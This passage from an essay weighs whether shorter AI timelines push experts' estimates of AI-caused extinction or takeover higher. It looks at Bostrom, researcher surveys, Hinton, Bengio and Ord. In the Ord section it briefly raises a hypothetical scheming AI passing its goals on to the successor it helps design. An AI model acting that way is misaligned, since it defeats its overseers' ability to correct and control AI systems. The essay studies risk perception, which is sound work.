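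Another objection concerned the 97% threshold. Bostrom writes in a footnote that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of people who would die. A commenter pointed out that the arithmetic would then also favour killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find this horrifying, though it is arguably better than a 97% chance of extinction, because the survivors could have children and rebuild.

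Bostrom answered that it would be highly misleading to say he had shown that a 97% risk is acceptable. He had shown only that, on his assumptions, launching at any risk below 97% would raise average life expectancy. The basic model leaves out fairness and people's dislike of gambling with their lives, so he added other models. He also thought there might be a moral difference between deliberately killing people and allowing technology to advance. The commenter accepted that Bostrom did not endorse the 97%, but replied that launching at high levels of risk could still be the better choice under his other models.

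Some of the disagreement was about facts. Several commenters complained that Bostrom had not estimated the chance that medicine would greatly extend life without superintelligence, which would make waiting much less harmful. He had included a scenario in which death rates fall sharply before launch, but did not say how likely it was. In that scenario the best pause was longer, though not dramatically longer unless people cared a lot about the distant future. He agreed in the discussion that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but said that it had so far been slow.

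Others thought he had left out the worst outcomes, in which a small group might use an obedient superintelligence to dominate everyone else forever. Bostrom's models treat a successful launch as good for everybody, so they do not include this danger. Someone who considered it likely could reject his advice while agreeing with him about the chance of extinction.

### Whether his estimate moved

The most direct evidence comes from a listener's summary of Bostrom's 2024 interview with Boeree. A forum user had guessed that Bostrom's p(doom) must have fallen, since the public was now paying attention to the risk and he was writing about utopia. The listener replied that it had risen, at least when it included dangers other than AI, but warned that this was a paraphrase. The reply doesn't establish whether his estimate for AI alone had also risen.

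According to the same summary, Bostrom's timeline had shortened slightly faster than he expected, and he now found a slow or medium-speed takeoff more credible relative to a fast one than he had before. A slower takeoff gives people more chances to notice and fix problems, which could make up for having fewer years to prepare. His estimate of the risk from AI could therefore have stayed much the same even though he had changed his mind about timelines and takeoff speed.

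His later comments are also mixed. In the undated *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, he told Raskin that the difficulty of aligning AI had turned out to be "an unfortunate vindication" of his warnings, and that he would have preferred to be wrong. On his website, he jokes that humanity could have used the years since *Superintelligence* to prepare, but mostly spent them on the couch eating potato chips. He would be unlikely to say either if he thought the danger had largely gone away.

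In August 2026 Bostrom told Watson that alignment was still far from solved and that the risk remained considerable. He also thought things had gone better than people might have feared. He said the world was not especially peaceful, but it was a better place to develop superintelligence than it would have been during the world wars or the Cold War.

In the 2026 paper, Bostrom writes that launching superintelligence "entails substantial risk", and he calls Yudkowsky and Soares extremely pessimistic, so his own estimate is probably well below theirs. In one of his models, the planners do not know how dangerous AGI is and give equal weight to seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%. The average of these levels, 50%, is not his p(doom), because he chose them to cover a wide range of possibilities and says that some of the extreme values he uses may be unrealistic.

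| Date | Statement | What it covers | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | At least 25% | All existential risks, no deadline | First-hand |
| 2013 | 10% to 20% is typical | All existential risks this century | His report of other people's estimates |
| 2014 | Catastrophe a plausible default outcome | Superintelligence | First-hand, no number |
| About 2014 | Less than 50% | Doom, in a lecture on AI | A forum user's recollection |
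| 2019 | Bigger threat than climate change | AI | Quoted in the press, no number |
| 2024 | Has gone up | At least all dangers together | A listener's paraphrase |
| 2026 | "Substantial" | Launching superintelligence | First-hand, no number |
| August 2026 | Still considerable | Alignment | Interview, no number |

Nothing in this record shows that Bostrom's estimate of the risk from AI fell. Häggström, who is angry about the paper and has no obvious reason to protect Bostrom, also thinks Bostrom still holds his earlier view that premature superintelligence could well cause human extinction. Bostrom's estimate could still have moved moderately in either direction, because words like "substantial" and "considerable" could describe anything from about 10% to well over 50%.

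But Bostrom's risk estimate seems unlikely to have risen as Yudkowsky's did. Both men began with much the same argument, and both came to think that superintelligence might be close. Yudkowsky became almost certain that it would kill everyone, while Bostrom still describes the outcome as open and thinks that some things have gone better than he might have feared. If their timelines had determined their risk estimates, those estimates should have ended up closer together.

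## Comparing the early pessimists with other forecasters

Yudkowsky and Bostrom ended up with very different risk estimates, but two people are too few to show how much timelines usually affect such estimates. They also differ in temperament and ethics, and either difference could have hidden the effect of a shorter timeline. If having less time to prepare generally makes people more afraid, the thousands of other researchers who now expect AI sooner should have become more afraid too.

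### Four surveys of machine learning researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that was for years a project of MIRI, has put nearly identical questions to machine learning researchers in four surveys. In the latest, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, researchers expected advanced AI sooner than before and gave a higher chance of disaster. According to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and analysed 1,580 replies. Asked when there would be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, researchers gave a combined answer of 2042, five years earlier than the 2023 answer.

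The researchers also estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate rose from 5% to 10%, as we would expect if shorter timelines raise risk estimates.

The account fits the earlier surveys much less well. Between 2016 and 2023 the expected date moved 14 years closer, mostly after 2022, while the median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome stayed at 5%.

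| Survey | Researchers | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5%, extremely bad outcome |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5%, extremely bad outcome |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5%, extremely bad outcome; 5%, extinction or disempowerment |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10%, extinction or disempowerment |

The two risk questions measure different things. For the "extremely bad" question, AI Impacts told people to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist one day, and to divide 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The percentage they gave to "extremely bad" is a conditional risk, averaged over all the dates when AI might arrive. The question about extinction or disempowerment is about total risk.

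Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers' expected date moved 12 years closer. If each year of safety work removes 2% of the remaining risk, losing 12 years raises a 5% risk to only 6.4%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so many would still write 5%. If each year removes 5% of the remaining risk, the same loss raises it to about 9%, and the median estimate should have risen. The unchanged median is therefore evidence against a large effect of timelines on risk estimates, but rounding could have masked a small one.

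Other results from those years count against even a small effect. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the average probability of extreme outcomes, good and bad together, fell slightly after 2022. The share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance dropped from 48% to 38%.

The doubling of the median in 2024 also makes the change in people's answers look bigger than it was. Across the three versions of the extinction question, 51% of people gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached 10%. The average for the general version rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. The 1,321 answers to that version in 2023 had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). With answers so scattered, chance alone could explain much of the two-point rise.

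### How samples and wording affect the answers

These medians come from different groups, so they don't show whether anyone changed their mind. In 2022 AI Impacts invited researchers from two conferences, and in 2023 it widened the pool to six venues. The new respondents might have had shorter timelines and been less worried about the risk, which could have produced the same medians even if nobody from 2022 had changed their estimates. AI Impacts reports in its methods *FAQ* that the wider pool gave similar answers on existential risk, which makes a large distortion less likely.

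Forecast dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2024, AI Impacts reported a 50% chance of machines being able to do every task (high-level machine intelligence) by 2042, but of being able to take over every occupation only by 2098, although the two events are close to being the same. Someone who says that AI researchers expect human-level AI in 2042 is therefore choosing the question about tasks over the one about occupations. The date also depends on how the answers are analysed. Each researcher gives a few pairs of years and probabilities, and *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that an analyst has to fit a curve to each set of answers and then combine the curves, both of which involve judgement.

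Risk estimates also depend on wording. In 2023 the median estimate was 5% for extinction or disempowerment from any advance in AI, but 10% when the question named humans' inability to control AI as the cause. The second event is included in the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the five-point gap between the wordings is as large as the rise from 2023 to 2024.

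Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking researchers about extinction encourages them to treat it as a serious possibility. If so, all the estimates may be too high. The objection matters less for comparisons over time, because the same wording should inflate every year's answers similarly. AI Impacts also found that in 2023, people who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5%. This was the same as everyone else's median, so people already committed to worrying about AI did not produce the figure.

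One comparison within the 2023 survey fits the idea that shorter timelines raise risk estimates. Researchers who took their first degrees in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than the rest, and their median risk estimates were higher. But they may also differ in what they read or work on, and expected dates predicted risk estimates poorly across the groups in Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey.

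Individual researchers disagree with each other by far more than any of these shifts. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* quotes figures from the 2024 survey, in which a quarter of researchers put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more. If timelines explained nearly all of this disagreement, the people at 25% should expect AI much sooner than the people at 1%. The answers from 2023 are public, so someone could test this by comparing each researcher's expected date for AI with their risk estimate.

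### Asking the same people again

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) avoids the problem of changing samples by comparing answers from the same 264 people in summer 2025 and spring 2026. They were AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). They rated how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

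Although these average increases were small, 15% of participants went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. An average can barely change even when many individuals change a lot in opposite directions, and this could also have happened among the machine learning researchers.

The repeated question was about impact, and people can expect an enormous impact without expecting a catastrophe. In the same round, 70% of the superforecasters thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. That threshold is so far below extinction that the figure is almost no use for estimating p(doom).

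The 2026 panel could still provide a good test of the strong form of the timeline-driven account. Kauk notes that superforecasters and specialists in an earlier forecasting tournament disagreed about extinction risks by roughly a factor of ten. In the 2026 panel, the median AGI dates were 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts, assuming AGI arrives this century. If the strong form is right, two groups with such similar dates should now give similar estimates of extinction risk.

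### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, both became publicly alarmed in 2023 and said that human-level AI now looked much closer. They fit the timeline-driven account better than anyone at MIRI does.

Hinton left Google that spring to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he had once thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but no longer thought so. His new guess, which he held without much confidence, was 5 to 20 years.

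Hinton had been gloomy about the outcome long before that. In the New Yorker's 2015 profile of Bostrom, he expected such AI "no sooner than 2070" and placed himself in "the camp that is hopeless". He thought that political systems would use it to terrorise people, and that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, but he carried on with his research. Eight years later his expected date had moved decades closer, and he gave up his job to warn people. The account would predict this of someone who had always thought advanced AI dangerous but had not felt it was urgent.

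In December 2024 Hinton told the BBC that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within thirty years. Because this estimate has a deadline, the horizon effect could account for much of it. Suppose that in 2015 he had given AI of this kind a 10% chance of arriving within thirty years and a 20% chance of causing extinction if it did (both figures are invented). His thirty-year risk estimate would have been 2%. If he then became almost certain that it would arrive within thirty years, his estimate would rise to nearly 20%.

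Besides shorter timelines, Hinton cites a change in his view of how well machines learn. For most of his career he assumed that making neural networks more like the brain would make them better, but in early 2023 he decided that digital systems might already have the better way of learning. He estimated that GPT-4 had about a hundredth as many connections as a human brain, yet knew far more than any one person. Thousands of copies of a model can also share what each has learned almost at once, which people can't do. This change of view gave him reason to expect advanced AI sooner and to think it would be a more formidable opponent whenever it arrived. It probably raised both his timeline-related worry and his estimate of conditional risk, but his statements don't show how much it raised each.

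In 2024 Hinton said that his own estimate of the risk was above 50%, but that he gave a lower figure publicly because other experts saw less danger.

Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that leading researchers, himself included, had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away but now believed it could come within a few years or decades. That month he told the Australian broadcaster ABC that he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 20%.

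Bengio already knew the arguments. He had read *Human Compatible*, computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book about the danger of giving powerful machines the wrong goals, and it had not changed the direction of his work. He later wrote about how hard it is for researchers to accept that their life's work might do great harm, and he has described worrying about his children and grandson. Shorter timelines seem to have made him act on the arguments, but part of what changed was his willingness to face a risk that had been there all along. Carlsmith made a similar correction to his own 5% estimate.

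### Ord's ten per cent

The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate is a clearer test because he gave it before the recent progress. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at 10%. He explained that year that he had multiplied two estimates: about a 50% chance that humanity would build something more intelligent than itself in that time, and about a 20% chance that, if it did, humanity would not remain in charge of its own future.

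Ord's timelines have since shortened considerably. In July 2026 his median date was 2038 for "transformative AI", which he described as able to take over the world and at least double the pace of science. In 2020 he had given even odds of a similar development within the century. The definitions differ, but that is unlikely to explain a change of this size.

His 80% range in 2026 ran from about three years to more than a hundred. If he splits the remaining 20% equally between the two ends, he gives roughly a 90% chance of transformative AI within a century. Multiplying that by his old 20% conditional risk would give a total of about 18%. The change in dates alone could therefore nearly double his estimate, but the estimate could exceed 20% only if he also came to think that early AI was more dangerous.

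Ord has given reasons both to raise and to lower the conditional risk. In a 2024 lecture looking back at *The Precipice*, he noted that language models learn a great deal about human values from text, unlike the game-playing systems he had in mind when he wrote the book, but also that companies had begun to race each other. In 2026 he thought gradual AI self-improvement looked somewhat safer than Yudkowsky's old picture of a single program rewriting itself, because people could watch it and correct mistakes. He also thought it could make things worse, because AI might speed up capabilities research more than safety research, and a scheming system could pass its goals on to the one it helped design. He wants a moratorium on superintelligence, and pointed out that even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths.

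He argues against treating his median as a forecast of what will happen in 2038. He says that recent advances have been greatest in tasks where a computer can check the answer, and that nobody knows how many further abilities AGI would require. He thinks governments should prepare both for AGI next year and for AGI after 2040. Such broad timelines make the timeline-driven account harder to test, because someone who gives real weight to every decade of the century can move their median by many years without ruling out any date they had thought possible.

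### The alarm of late 2026

People outside MIRI have also grown more alarmed as AI has come to seem closer. In September 2026 Paul Christiano said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how the mood darkened further that November. The most influential new evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It found that progress at Anthropic on well-specified tests was roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Daniel Kokotajlo concluded that an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 after all, and said he was "scared, sad, and angry".

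The account predicts this pattern, but most of the statements concern the next few months or years. In 2023, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with no deadline. The horizon effect alone could turn that view into a meaningful near-term risk. Ajeya Cotra's warning goes further. She expects that if AI research feeds on itself in this way, the resulting systems could easily overpower humanity. This belief is about how powerful AI would become, and she could have held it even if she expected the intelligence explosion in 2060.

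People with similar timelines still disagree widely about the danger. In February 2026, 59 attendees at a meeting answered a poll on AGI and existential risk. Their median date for AGI was 2033, within a year of the median among MIRI's researchers in 2023. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. The five MIRI researchers who gave estimates in 2021 had a median of 70%.

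| Person or group | Change in timeline | Change in stated risk | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers, 2022 to 2023 | 2059 to 2047 | Median stays at 5% | Survey answers only |
| Machine learning researchers, 2023 to 2024 | 2047 to 2042 | Median 5% to 10%, mean 16% to 18% | Survey answers only |
| Hinton, 2015 to 2024 | 2070 or later, to 5 to 20 years from 2023 | "Hopeless", to 10% to 20% within thirty years | AI is nearer, and digital systems may learn better than brains |
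| Bengio, up to 2023 | Decades or centuries, to years or decades | Little public concern, to about 20% | AI is nearer, and he had avoided the question |
| Ord, 2020 to 2026 | Even odds within a century, to a median of 2038 | 10% in 2020; wants a moratorium in 2026 | Gradual progress is easier to watch, but safety may fall behind |

### Who becomes known as a pessimist

The early pessimists are poor evidence about people in general because they became known for worrying about AI when almost everybody thought it was far away. People who would have worried only about imminent AI had no reason to join them.

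Suppose that in 2005 a hundred people think about AI, and all expect AGI in 2060. Ten believe it would be deadly whenever it came, and the other 90 would worry only if it were less than 15 years off. The ten write essays, start an institute and become known as pessimists. By 2025 everyone expects AGI in 2035, and the other 90 become alarmed as well. A historian who studied only the first ten would conclude that timelines had no effect, even though shorter timelines had alarmed the other 90.

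The historian would make the opposite mistake by studying only famous converts. Hinton and Bengio are well-known examples because they changed their minds suddenly and in public. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, watched the same progress and continued to dismiss fears of extinction. Public testimony about AI risk has a similar bias. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. The article also reports that Palisade acknowledged finding them through its own contacts and that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say.

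AI Impacts reduces this problem by writing to every researcher it can reach who has published at its chosen venues, with an invitation that doesn't mention risk. Its respondents are much closer to the 90 than to the ten. So their small and uneven response to shorter timelines is harder to dismiss than the record of MIRI's leaders, who were always the least likely to need a near date to be afraid. But AI Impacts probably reaches too few of the researchers who see the newest systems first, because leading AI companies publish less than they used to.
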